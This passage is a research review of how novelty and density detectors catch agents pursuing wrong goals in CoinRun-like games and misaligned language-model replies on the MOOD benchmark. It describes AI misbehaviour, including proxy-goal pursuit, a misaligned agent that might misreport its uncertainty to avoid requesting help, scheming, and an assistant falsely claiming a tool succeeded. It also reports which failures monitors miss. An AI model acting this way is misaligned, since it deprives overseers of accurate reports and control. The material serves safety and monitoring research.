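Factory inspection has the same problem. Structural anomalies, such as scratches, change the look of a small area. *EviRef* (2026) reports that conventional detectors, including density models, score close to the maximum on several collections of such defects. Logical anomalies break a rule about the presence, number, position or combination of parts. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) notes that general-purpose detectors struggle with these because they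 model what is normal locally, while the strongest methods model the composition of the whole image. A misplaced coin or a surplus of keys would count as a logical anomaly.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, measured how much harder detection becomes when a misleading feature is still present. They trained a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which 70% of waterbirds appeared against water and 70% of landbirds against land. They then tested detectors on two kinds of OOD image: water and land scenes without the birds, and unrelated pictures such as house numbers.

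With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar photographs, the Mahalanobis distance of the classifier's features flagged 99% of the unrelated pictures but only 31% of the scenes without birds. In a second task, where grey hair mostly appeared with male faces, the same score flagged 98% of the unrelated pictures but only 21% of the photographs of bald men.

An empty lake resembles CoinRun's end wall without the coin, because the feature that accompanied the target remains when the target is gone. The classifier labelled 94% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds. When Ming and colleagues raised the share of matching backgrounds from 50% to 90%, the share of empty scenes missed by a score based on the classifier's outputs rose from 60% to 74%, although results varied widely between runs. If this carries over to agents, a proxy's failure is harder to detect when the proxy correlates strongly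 with the goal, which also makes the proxy easy to learn.

The comparison with agents is limited because these scores used a classifier's features, which may have lost information about the birds that the raw image still contains. However, *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still treats shared context as a complication for detectors and proposes a method to reduce its effect.

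### Never seen, rarely seen or invisible

How well a density model could detect the shift depends on whether the features that the shift separates ever appeared apart in training. In the original CoinRun experiment, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the true training distribution gives any level with a moved coin a density of zero. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, point out that in theory an exact density perfectly separates zero-density inputs from familiar ones, which all score above zero.

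Learned models spread some density over everything, and an example from Zhang and colleagues shows how a small error can make detection fail. Suppose a million familiar images are equally likely, and a model shifts 1% of the probability from them to 10,000 unfamiliar images, divided evenly. Each unfamiliar image now has a slightly higher probability than each familiar one. Yet the model's average log-likelihood on familiar data is only 0.01 nats below the best possible, and 99% of the images it generates are familiar. With only 100 unfamiliar images, the same failure requires a shortfall of only about 0.0001 nats. An operator therefore cannot conclude from a good fit or realistic samples that a model assigns low density to coins in the middle of a level.

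In other cases, training does include examples where the features are separated, but too few to correct the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse in small mazes. In one task, the cheese was in the top left corner on most training levels. Agents trained in the ordinary way learned to seek the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere on about 10% of levels. A version of Keys and Chests also required about 10%. In a task where the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two on about 1% of levels was enough.

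These shares limit any detector whose operator sets the threshold on the same training levels. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, meaning those where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour, and let $f$ be the share of all training levels that the detector flags. The flagged distinguishing levels are part of all flagged levels, so $\alpha\times\text{recall}\le f$, or

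$$\text{recall}\le\frac{f}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner on 5% of training levels, which is below the share that corrected the agent. A detector that flags 1% of training levels can then catch at most 20% of the levels where the cheese is away from the corner. The same limit holds in deployment if such levels come from the same generator there, as they did in these experiments. It applies to any score used with this threshold, including one from a perfect density model or one that doesn't use density.

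When distinguishing levels make up less than 1% of training, the inequality allows full recall at the same threshold. Zhang and colleagues prove that no test can separate two overlapping distributions perfectly, so some error remains. The detector must also rank the rare levels above all ordinary levels that happen to look odd.

Training can use the intended reward to pick out rare levels more directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where the agent has the most regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on every mix of the available levels. The strongest version of this training was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000.

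That version calculated the best return exactly, which is rarely possible in practice. When the method had to estimate the best return, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. If no training level is distinguishing, the method helps only if it can create such levels by editing others. Even so, regret measures how much return a mistake would lose, unlike density, which measures only how rare a level is.

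A density model can't detect a difference that doesn't change the observations. If the inputs from two situations have the same distribution, so does every score computed from them, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Shah and colleagues' anti-expert comes close to this case. The correct order of the spheres changes each episode, so a partner on a wrong route looks like one on a right route until the first penalty, which arrives only after the agent has visited a wrong sphere.

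Before that penalty, no agent with the same inputs could tell the two partners apart, so the early mistakes come from missing information as much as from a wrong goal. When a policy cannot observe which level it is in, Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly weaken their guarantee by the regret that even the best single policy would have. A monitor can also receive less information than the agent. If an agent reads text messages but its monitor receives only the camera images, a message could send the agent towards the wrong goal without changing the novelty score.

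A difference can be present in the input and still be hard for a density model to detect. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that is trained to predict whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may instead learn to predict the label a human engineer would give. The two goals lead to different predictions on adversarial code that misleads the engineer, and such code could consist entirely of ordinary lines.

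### A moved coin compared with a change of contrast

Even if a density model has learned that coins belong next to walls, other differences between levels also affect the likelihood it assigns. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one training level in a thousand has the coin away from the wall and that the model matches the training distribution exactly. Moving the coin away from the wall would then lower a level's log-likelihood by $\log 1000$, or about 6.9 nats.

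Suppose also that the log-likelihoods of ordinary levels have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 500 nats, because some levels have more platforms, enemies and background detail than others. If a shift lowers every log-likelihood by the same amount $\Delta$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor $\sqrt2$ is there because the AUROC compares two random levels, each with its own scatter. For the moved coin, $6.9/707$ is about 0.01 and the AUROC is about 0.504. If the coin could be in any of 100 places with equal probability, each particular place would cost another 4.6 nats, which raises the AUROC only to 0.506.

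Changing the contrast affects nearly every pixel. If this lowers a level's log-likelihood by 1,000 nats, the AUROC is about 0.92. At a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the detector flags 37% of levels with changed contrast but only 1.04% of levels with a moved coin. It would have to average the scores of about 21,000 independent levels to detect moved coins as well as it detects changed contrast from a single level.

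In this illustration, the detector responds well to the change in contrast, which Langosco and colleagues gave as an example of a capability failure, but it barely responds to the shift that exposes a wrong goal. Even the response to contrast is uncertain, because a likelihood inversion could make low-contrast images score as more familiar.

The outcome depends on $\Delta/\sigma$, and both numbers could be very different in practice. If the coin never moved in training, an exact model would make $\Delta$ infinite. A learned model would give a finite value that we can only find by testing.

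### Would it help to model object positions?

Most of the 500 nats in the illustration come from scenery, which a detector could leave out. Suppose it receives a short list of object positions and models the distance between the coin and the end wall. In training, this distance is always one tile, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1 tiles. A coin 20 tiles from the wall is then 190 standard deviations from the mean, which lowers the log-likelihood by about 18,000 nats. The log-likelihood of a few normally distributed measurements usually varies by only one or two nats, so the detector would raise an alarm as soon as the coin's position was available. It would probably also detect a coin position that lowers the log-likelihood by only 6.9 nats.

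This answer works well for CoinRun, and it shows that densities themselves are not the obstacle. But whoever chose to measure the distance between coin and wall already suspected that it mattered. The same measurement would be useless in another maze that Langosco and colleagues built, where the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. A detector for this failure would have to compare colours with shapes, and one for Keys and Chests would have to count keys and chests.

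A designer who suspects that the coin's position matters can also vary it in training, and in CoinRun varying it on 2% of levels was enough. The knowledge needed to build the detector may therefore be enough to correct the agent. The detector is still useful when retraining is impossible, or as a backup in case the correction fails.

It may be hard to predict which features an agent will adopt as its goal. Brown and Young found that their maze agents usually followed shape more than colour. The agent in the yellow gem study did the opposite, although both studies trained agents on images with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. Earlier training also mattered. When Brown and Young trained an agent on one object and then on another, features of the first object still had some influence, even if the second object shared none of them. An agent that once learned to seek crosses might still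 go to a cross later, and a density model trained on data from both stages would score that cross as familiar.

Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. It describes each object by a list $\phi$ of its features. If the agent starts without preferences, training on a goal object $\phi_g$ gives another object $\phi'$ a value proportional to

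$$\phi'\cdot SS^{\top}\phi_g.$$

The matrix $S$ represents how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. Objects that resemble the goal in features the network learns readily therefore gain the most value. Using the same 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, the model predicted preferences better than the alternatives tested. It also worked for agents trained in two stages, even though it was fitted only to agents trained in one.

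A method like this could tell designers which features to monitor. So far, it has worked with one type of agent in one type of maze. The researchers had chosen the maze's colours and shapes, so they had a list of its features, which designers would not have for a robot in a kitchen.

A detector could instead monitor the relation between every pair of measurements. With 50 measurements, there are 1,225 pairs. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, almost every observation would raise one. Keeping the total near 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 122,500 for each pair. A coin 190 standard deviations out of place would still easily trigger an alarm. But training data contain many exact regularities that have nothing to do with the goal, such as a background that always appears with the same kind of platform, and breaking any of these would trigger an alarm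 too.

Monitoring how parts are arranged can also make a detector worse at finding local defects. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) describes an inspection system with separate components for local defects and for the arrangement of parts. On a collection that contains only local defects, the system's AUROC was 0.991 with the local components alone and 0.784 with all of them.

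Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off with learned features. When they selected the features that best separated one OOD collection from familiar photographs, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. They needed the OOD images to make this selection. In the case they examined most closely, the best features for one collection made detection worse on two others.

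### What a density leaves undetermined

Even with the right variables, the result depends on the coordinates used to represent them. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that an anomaly should remain an anomaly after any change of coordinates that loses no information. Densities violate this principle because, under the change-of-variables rule, they fall where the change spreads points apart and rise where it pushes them together.

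Suppose the coin's position $x$, as a fraction of the level's length, has density $2x$, so that coins near the start are rare. These are the densities of two coins when a designer records the position in three different ways:

| Recorded value | Coin at 0.2 | Coin at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x^4$ | 12.5 | 0.62 |

The coin near the start is more unusual than the other coin in the first row and less unusual in the last. In the middle row, all positions are equally unusual. Yet anyone can recover $x$ from any of the three values.

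Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for almost any data and any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density equal to that score. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. Typicality tests have the same problem, since every input passes them in coordinates that make the density uniform. The problem persists even when the variables are meaningful, such as object positions.

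Zhang and colleagues reply that a point with zero density keeps zero density in any coordinates, so a combination that never occurs under the training distribution remains detectable. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that real image datasets are fully separate, because even slight Gaussian noise would make them overlap. They also note that deep density models spread probability over the whole input space. Both arguments apply to CoinRun. If the game engine always puts the coin by the wall during training, a moved coin has zero density under the training distribution, but a learned model will still give it a positive density that depends on the coordinates.

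Their proof covers continuous inputs and does not directly apply to text, although how one splits text into units affects probabilities in a comparable way. A ratio of two densities, such as the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues, avoids the problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. However, the density in the denominator amounts to a guess about what anomalies look like.

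Some such guess is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues prove that for practically any score, some unfamiliar distribution produces exactly the same scores as the familiar one, so the detector flags both at the same rate. In their example, the familiar data have two independent, normally distributed coordinates, and the unfamiliar data differ only in that the second coordinate always has the same sign as the first. Each coordinate by itself is still normally distributed. The density of the familiar data depends only on the distance from the origin, which has the same distribution in both cases, so even a perfect model of that density has an AUROC of 0.5.

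Whether a density model can detect a shift depends on the shift's direction. If the training data had coordinates with matching signs and the later data had independent ones, half of the new points would fall where the training density is zero. A wrong goal shows up in this more detectable direction, when features that were linked in training separate. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent a density model from detecting a moved coin, but it rules out a single score that works for every shift.

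Li and colleagues add that a density answers a different question from the one an operator asks. The operator wants the probability that an input is OOD. Let $p$ be the density of familiar data, $q$ that of OOD data and $\pi$ the share of inputs that are OOD. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

An input is probably familiar if $p(x)$ is much higher than $q(x)$ and probably OOD if $p(x)$ is much lower, regardless of how high or low $p(x)$ itself is. A density model estimates only $p$.

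Their simplest example draws familiar data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model with mean 0 fits the familiar data exactly and has an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's mean far to the left ruins the fit but raises the AUROC towards 0.921, the best possible value. The model then ranks larger numbers as more novel, which is right for this OOD data but would be wrong if the OOD data had mean −2.

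Trained models show the same tension between fitting familiar data and detecting OOD data. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to features of ImageNet photographs, then gradually replaced the fitted covariances with an identity matrix. As they did, the model fit familiar data less well but steadily improved at detecting OOD data. Among RealNVP models of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, those with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs.

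In these experiments, the true density of the photographs was unknown, so Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true source of the familiar data and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted new samples worse than the first, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45, but its AUROC against celebrity faces was higher, at 0.98 compared with 0.96. This small gain comes from a single pair of datasets.

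For a warning about goals, $q$ would have to describe the situations in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions. Many OOD inputs are nothing of the kind, and some in-distribution inputs are, if training contained a few distinguishing levels. Novelty and wrong goals can therefore occur together or separately. The four combinations below leave capability failures aside:

| | The agent pursues the intended goal | The agent pursues the wrong goal |
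|---|---|---|
| The input scores as novel | False alarm: the scenery is new, and the agent still fetches the coin. | Correct alarm: the coin has moved in a level with new scenery, although the scenery alone may have caused the alarm. |
| The input scores as familiar | Correct silence: the agent fetches the coin in an ordinary level. | Missed failure: the coin has moved, but the level's likelihood is within the usual range. |

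## What happened when novelty detectors watched agents that pursue the wrong goal?

In the most detailed test, Trinh and colleagues let the CoinRun agent that runs to the wall ask for help on levels with a moved coin. The agent had learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. A second PPO agent, trained on levels with moved coins, was the expert that stood in for a human supervisor. When the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its action for that time step only.

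The researchers ran every experiment on 1,000 levels and compared the methods' average rewards when the agent received help on the same share of time steps. They did not set a penalty for asking for help, because how much a supervisor's time matters relative to a mistake varies widely between applications. Here an alarm is a request for help, and a detector is useful if its requests lead to more coins than the same number of requests made in some other way.

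### Alarms from the agent's own uncertainty

At each step, the agent's network computes a number called a logit for every possible action, converts the logits into probabilities and draws an action. Trinh and colleagues began with five measures of uncertainty based on these outputs:

- the probability of the most likely action
- the highest logit
- the probability of the action drawn
- the logit of the action drawn
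- the entropy of the whole distribution

The agent asked for help when one of the first four scores fell below its threshold, or when the entropy rose above its threshold. Each threshold was a percentile of the same score on ordinary levels.

All five scores raised the average reward above that of the agent alone, even when it asked for help very rarely, and they did about equally well. But most of the requests came at the far wall. The agent rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the important difference from training.

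Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realise at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so it had little experience of standing there while the level continued. Its uncertainty could rise because that situation is unfamiliar, even if its network had never learned to recognise a coin.

The request rates at different thresholds also show that the scores barely distinguished steps on levels with a moved coin from steps on ordinary levels. By construction, a threshold at the 20th percentile flags 20% of steps on ordinary levels. On levels with a moved coin, it led to requests on very nearly 20% of steps, and the same held for other percentiles. Recall and the false positive rate were therefore nearly equal at these thresholds, which implies an AUROC near 0.5. This comparison is rough, because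 the expert's actions changed how the runs continued and most steps on a shifted level look ordinary anyway. The total could hide a brief signal when the coin appeared, but the researchers saw little sign of one in the runs either.

### Alarms from unusual observations

Since the agent's uncertainty rose too late, Trinh and colleagues turned to its observations. They used Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which trains a network $\phi$ to map familiar data into the smallest possible sphere around a centre $c$. The novelty score grows with the distance from that centre:

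$$s(x)=\|\phi(x)-c\|^2.$$

The researchers trained the novelty detector on observations from the agent's runs on ordinary levels. One version received the raw image, and the other received features from the penultimate layer of the agent's network. Training never included a coin in the middle of a level, so the researchers expected such a coin to get a high novelty score as soon as it appeared.

The version that used features clearly beat the action scores, while the version that used pixels barely did. The coin may have been too small to matter.

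A simpler baseline for both versions is an agent that asks for help with a fixed probability at every step, whatever it observes. Random asking clearly beat all five action scores and did about as well as Deep SVDD. This comparison matters more than the gain over the agent alone, because any help from an expert tends to raise the reward, even if the requests have nothing to do with the coin.

Trinh and colleagues suspect that asking for help at random did well because it brings in the expert earlier in the level. Suppose, for example, that the coin is in view for 20 steps before the agent jumps over it. If the agent asks for help on a random 10% of steps, the expert chooses two of those 20 actions on average, and at least one of them with probability $1-0.9^{20}$, or 88%. A detector that makes the same number of requests, but nearly all of them at the wall, gives the expert almost no chance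 to act before the jump.

Deep SVDD on features also spread its requests throughout the level, and the study found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of a misplaced coin. Some requests must have come before the agent passed the coin, which gives them a positive lead time, but random requests can have one too. Lead time is therefore informative only when compared with that of random requests made at the same rate. The study does not report lead times in steps, so its evidence on timing comes from inspecting the runs.

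### Was the information there to detect?

To see how much better a detector could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two comparison policies on levels with moved coins. Each learned by PPO when to use the agent's action and when to use the expert's. One took the raw image as input, and the other took the agent's features. Both collected far more coins than any detector or asking the expert at random, and more than the expert playing alone. Neither could serve as a real warning system, because they trained on examples of the shift, which a detector would have to recognise without any.

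The policy that received the raw image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. It asked consistently when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The image therefore contains enough information for a warning that comes early enough to be useful. Asking for help this rarely can still work, because a few well-timed actions can be enough to reach the coin.

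The policy that received the agent's features asked the expert for help 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to ask near ledges, where the expert could help decide whether to jump and how far. Many coins in its training data lay on ledges, so a policy can collect many of them by asking there, even if it cannot recognise a coin. A high reward therefore does not prove that a policy has noticed the shift.

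Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably do not represent the coin, which would explain why neither the action scores nor Deep SVDD on features reacted to it. This also fits Shah and colleagues' result with an invisible coin.

The evidence is indirect, however. Asking at ledges earned reward, so the policy could have ignored faint information about the coin. The features also came from a single late layer, and an earlier layer might represent the coin. A more direct test would be to train a classifier on each layer to detect whether a coin is in view.

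If the conclusion is right, a density fitted to an agent's own features instead of pixels could miss changes to the coin, because those features can leave the coin out. Features from a network trained for another purpose may be safer.

### What changes when the expert keeps control

A follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization with a Little Help from an Expert*, seems at first to contradict some of these results. Plaut, a co-author of both studies, summarises the follow-up in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* and lists it as under submission and available on request.

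In the follow-up, the maximum action probability was one of the two best signals, although it had lost to random asking in 2024. The other was a method called "Heuristic". More sophisticated detectors, including Deep SVDD and an ensemble (a group of separately trained networks), did not beat random asking. Two changes in the set-up help to reconcile the studies:

| | Trinh and colleagues | Czempin and colleagues |
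|---|---|---|
| After a request | The expert chooses one action | The expert plays the rest of the level |
| "Random" asking | A fixed chance at every step | A single draw at the start of each level |
| A fixed chance at every step | About as good as Deep SVDD | Called "Heuristic", one of the two best methods |
| Maximum action probability | Worse than a fixed chance at every step | One of the two best methods |
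| Deep SVDD | About as good as a fixed chance at every step | No better than a draw at the start |

The "Heuristic" is thus the earlier random baseline under a new name. It ignores the agent's observations in both studies.

The new rule about control probably explains why the maximum action probability did so much better, although Plaut's summary reports no test of this. When the agent asks for help at the wall, a single expert action achieves little because the agent goes back to pushing right. An expert that keeps control can often return to the coin, and the level then counts as a success even though the alarm came after the agent had pursued the wrong goal. If so, the improved result reflects recovery from the mistake and is weak evidence of early warning.

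Under the same rule, a fixed chance of handing control to the expert at every step also directs help disproportionately to levels where something has gone wrong, because those levels last longer. Suppose the chance is 1% and the agent takes 100 steps to reach the wall. If it picks up a coin there, the level ends, and the probability that the expert has taken over is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. If it has missed the coin, the level continues, and the probability rises to 99% by a time limit of 500 steps.

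Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm. If the wall killed the agent, both kinds of level in the example would end after 100 steps. The expert would take over in 63% of each, so the rule would no longer trigger more often in levels where the coin had moved. Some takeovers would still come in time, but only by chance. Plaut suggests changing CoinRun so that the agent dies when it achieves the wrong goal. That change would show how much of the maximum action probability's success depends on late alarms.

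CoinRun also leaves little room for improvement. Average rewards in the follow-up range from roughly 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, which implies that the agent reaches the coin on about four levels in five without help, presumably because it often runs into the coin. A perfect detector could add little more than a point, and Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best. A more harmful wrong goal would make useful and useless alarms easier to tell apart.

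A further problem with relying on an agent to request help is that, as Plaut acknowledges, a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut intends the approach as part of alignment training and does not claim that it can catch misaligned agents after deployment. A detector that receives only the camera image does not depend on the agent's cooperation, which is a reason to keep looking for a better detector of this kind despite the poor results so far.

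### A broader test of asking for help

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments: three simple grid worlds, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The test suite, YRC-Bench, is named for "yield and request control" because the agent can take control back after an expert helps it.

Each step under the expert's control reduces the total reward by a fraction $\alpha$ of the average reward per step that the expert earns alone. At $\alpha=1$, an agent that hands over every step ends up with a total of about zero. The final score is the area under the curve of average reward as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, so a method has to do well whether the penalty for using the expert is small or large.

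No method performed best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Scores based on the agent's logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments. Comparison policies trained on the test conditions did better with raw observations in 15 environments, similar to the result in CoinRun.

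The YRC-Bench results do not directly concern wrong goals. The benchmark includes CoinRun and Maze, but in both games the levels change from easy to hard while the relation between a proxy and the intended goal stays the same. The agent needs help mostly because it is not skilled enough.

The coin's small size is unlikely to be the only reason Deep SVDD failed in the goal experiments. Plaut suggests, plausibly, that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler shift than those detector researchers usually study. But Deep SVDD also did poorly in YRC-Bench, where many shifts are easier to see, including new object shapes and colours.

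Part of the problem may be how Danesh and colleagues used the detector. They left all its settings at the software's defaults, and their description of it is inconsistent. In the main text, the agent yields control when an observation is far from the centre of the sphere, but in the appendix it yields when the anomaly score is below the threshold, which would normally mean that the observation is familiar. This may be only a wording error, but if the code also yielded control below the threshold, the results would understate what Deep SVDD can do.

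Their method for setting thresholds is useful because it does not require the real expert. They simulate the test on ordinary levels, using the fully trained agent as the expert and a less trained version as the agent that needs help. To choose how weak that version should be, they have to know how well the real agent performs after the shift. They then use the threshold that works best in the simulation for the real test. In most environments, choosing the threshold on the real test conditions would have improved the results very little, but CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions.

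The rehearsal has another weakness when the agent's problem is a wrong goal. The less-trained agent fails because it lacks skill, and the fully trained agent that plays the expert has itself learned the wrong goal, which the rehearsal can't reveal on ordinary levels. An operator could therefore choose a threshold that suits capability failures but works poorly for goal failures.

### What Deep SVDD's failure implies for density models

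None of these studies tested a normalizing flow, a typicality test or a complexity-corrected score, and as of December 2026 there seems to be no published test of one on CoinRun or Maze with a moved goal. The suite by Mittag and colleagues includes two density-based detectors for reinforcement-learning agents, Mahalanobis distance and a kernel density estimate. But its test disturbs a moon lander's observations, actions or physics, and doesn't separate a proxy goal from the intended one. Kernel density estimates, which build a density by placing a small bump on every training point, also get worse as the number of dimensions grows, so success on a few sensor values is weak evidence that they would work on images.

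Deep SVDD is a different kind of model from a density estimator, and how much its failure implies depends on the input. The result for the agent's features is more general, because if those features have the same distribution wherever the coin is, neither a better density model nor a typicality test would help. This conclusion depends on the features omitting the coin, which the comparison policies suggest but do not prove.

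The result for pixels is much less conclusive. Deep SVDD's training favours a network that maps all familiar images close together, and nothing requires that network to preserve the coin's position. A flow can't discard the coin because it has to model every pixel, but its weakness is that it has to model all the scenery too. It could do better than Deep SVDD if it learned that coins belong beside walls, or worse if likelihood inversion made the new arrangement score as more familiar.

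The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of whether the repaired scores would help. In it, moving the coin lowered a level's log-likelihood by 6.9 nats, while the log-likelihoods of ordinary levels had a standard deviation of 500 nats. The resulting AUROC was about 0.504, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

A complexity correction could remove some of the variation due to scenery. Moving the coin would hardly change the size of the compressed image, so the 6.9 nats would remain. Suppose log-likelihood and compressed size had a correlation of −0.9, the weakest that Serrà and colleagues found for their models trained on CIFAR-10. The best possible linear correction would then reduce the standard deviation to

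$$500\sqrt{1-0.9^2}\approx 218 \text{ nats},$$

which raises the AUROC only to about 0.509. A typicality test would gain even less. The small drop moves some levels away from the usual log-likelihood and others closer to it, so the effects mostly cancel.

A likelihood ratio has a better chance in principle. If a second model predicts the scenery just as well but has not learned where coins belong, subtracting its log-likelihood could remove most of the irrelevant variation. Such a model is usually trained on randomly corrupted images, but the corruption may not prevent it from learning where coins belong while still letting it learn everything else.

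These figures depend on invented numbers, but the real ones would be straightforward to measure. Researchers could train a flow on frames from the agent's training levels, then score pairs of frames that differ only in where the coin is. The average difference within pairs would show how strongly the flow responds to the coin's position, and the spread of scores across ordinary frames would show how easily differences in scenery could hide that response. They could then run the agent on complete levels, count the steps between the first alarm and the jump over the coin, and compare the result with random alarms at the same rate.

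## Do density scores catch misaligned behaviour in language models?

Density scores have been tested more directly on language models than on game agents. A language model already assigns probabilities to text, so an operator can get a novelty score with little extra work. In 2026, researchers tried two such scores on seven kinds of misaligned conversation.

### Two density scores for text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its perplexity on a text of $T$ tokens is

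$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Bigr).$$

The sum is the text's log-likelihood, so perplexity ranks texts by their average log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Dividing by $T$ keeps long texts from scoring as novel just because they are long.

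The other score uses activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes the text. The detector fits a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the activations from familiar conversations. For a new conversation with activations $h$, the score is the Mahalanobis distance

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

The Gaussian's log-density is a constant minus $d^2/2$, so a larger distance always means a lower density. Perplexity measures how unusual the text is, while this distance measures how unusual the network's summary of it is.

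### A benchmark of failures left out of training

Commercial safety classifiers have been trained on examples of most known failures, so it is hard to test how they would handle a new one. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow dataset. They call their benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

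The monitors' training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The users' messages come from an existing collection, a language model wrote replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful the replies were. The researchers left seven kinds of failure out of the training set. To check for leaks, they had a judge model search samples of the training data for each kind's defining features. It usually found them in less than 1% of conversations, and the researchers attribute most of those matches to the judge's mistakes.

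They then fine-tuned a language model, which they call a guard model, to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They trained another model to predict the safe conversations token by token and used it to compute the perplexity score. For the Mahalanobis distance, they fitted the Gaussian to the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of each safe conversation.

The monitor combines the scores in a weighted sum:

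$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

It flags a conversation if $S$ exceeds a threshold that only 1% of safe, in-distribution test conversations exceed. Feng and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so neither the threshold nor $\lambda$ depended on the seven held-out failures. When they used both density scores, they rescaled the two and averaged them to get $S_{\text{OOD}}$.

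These are the shares of unsafe conversations the monitors flagged when built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters:

| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of unsafe reply | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
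| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The averages include the familiar kinds of unsafe reply. On the seven held-out failures alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%, so the best monitor still misses about three in five of these unsafe replies.

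Adding both scores raised the average by 5 to 8 percentage points in five of the six models tested. With both scores, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 36.7%, slightly more than a guard model 20 times its size. The exception was the largest Gemma model, whose average rose only from 40.4% to 40.8% and whose recall on scheming rose from 42.0% to 42.2%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit that model.

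The benefit is also smaller at a stricter threshold. With Gemma 2 9B and a false positive rate of 0.5%, the two scores raised average recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%.

Training the guard model on more varied examples of failure can help more than using density scores. For each held-out failure, Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six test sets. With Gemma 2 9B, this raised recall on scheming to 81.6%, compared with 51.4% using density scores. Average recall over the seven failures was about 52%. Part of the improvement comes from similarities between test sets, since the two kinds of tool deception are closely related. Density scores did better on jailbreaks and slightly better on sycophancy and controlling replies, and they require no examples of failure.

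### Why some failures go almost unnoticed

Feng and colleagues examined perplexity token by token to see where it helps. A sycophantic reply contains flattery throughout, so many of its tokens are surprising, while deception about a tool may involve only a few unusual tokens. In one test conversation, a user asks for a workout playlist, the music tool returns an error, and the assistant falsely announces, in ordinary wording, that it has created the playlist.

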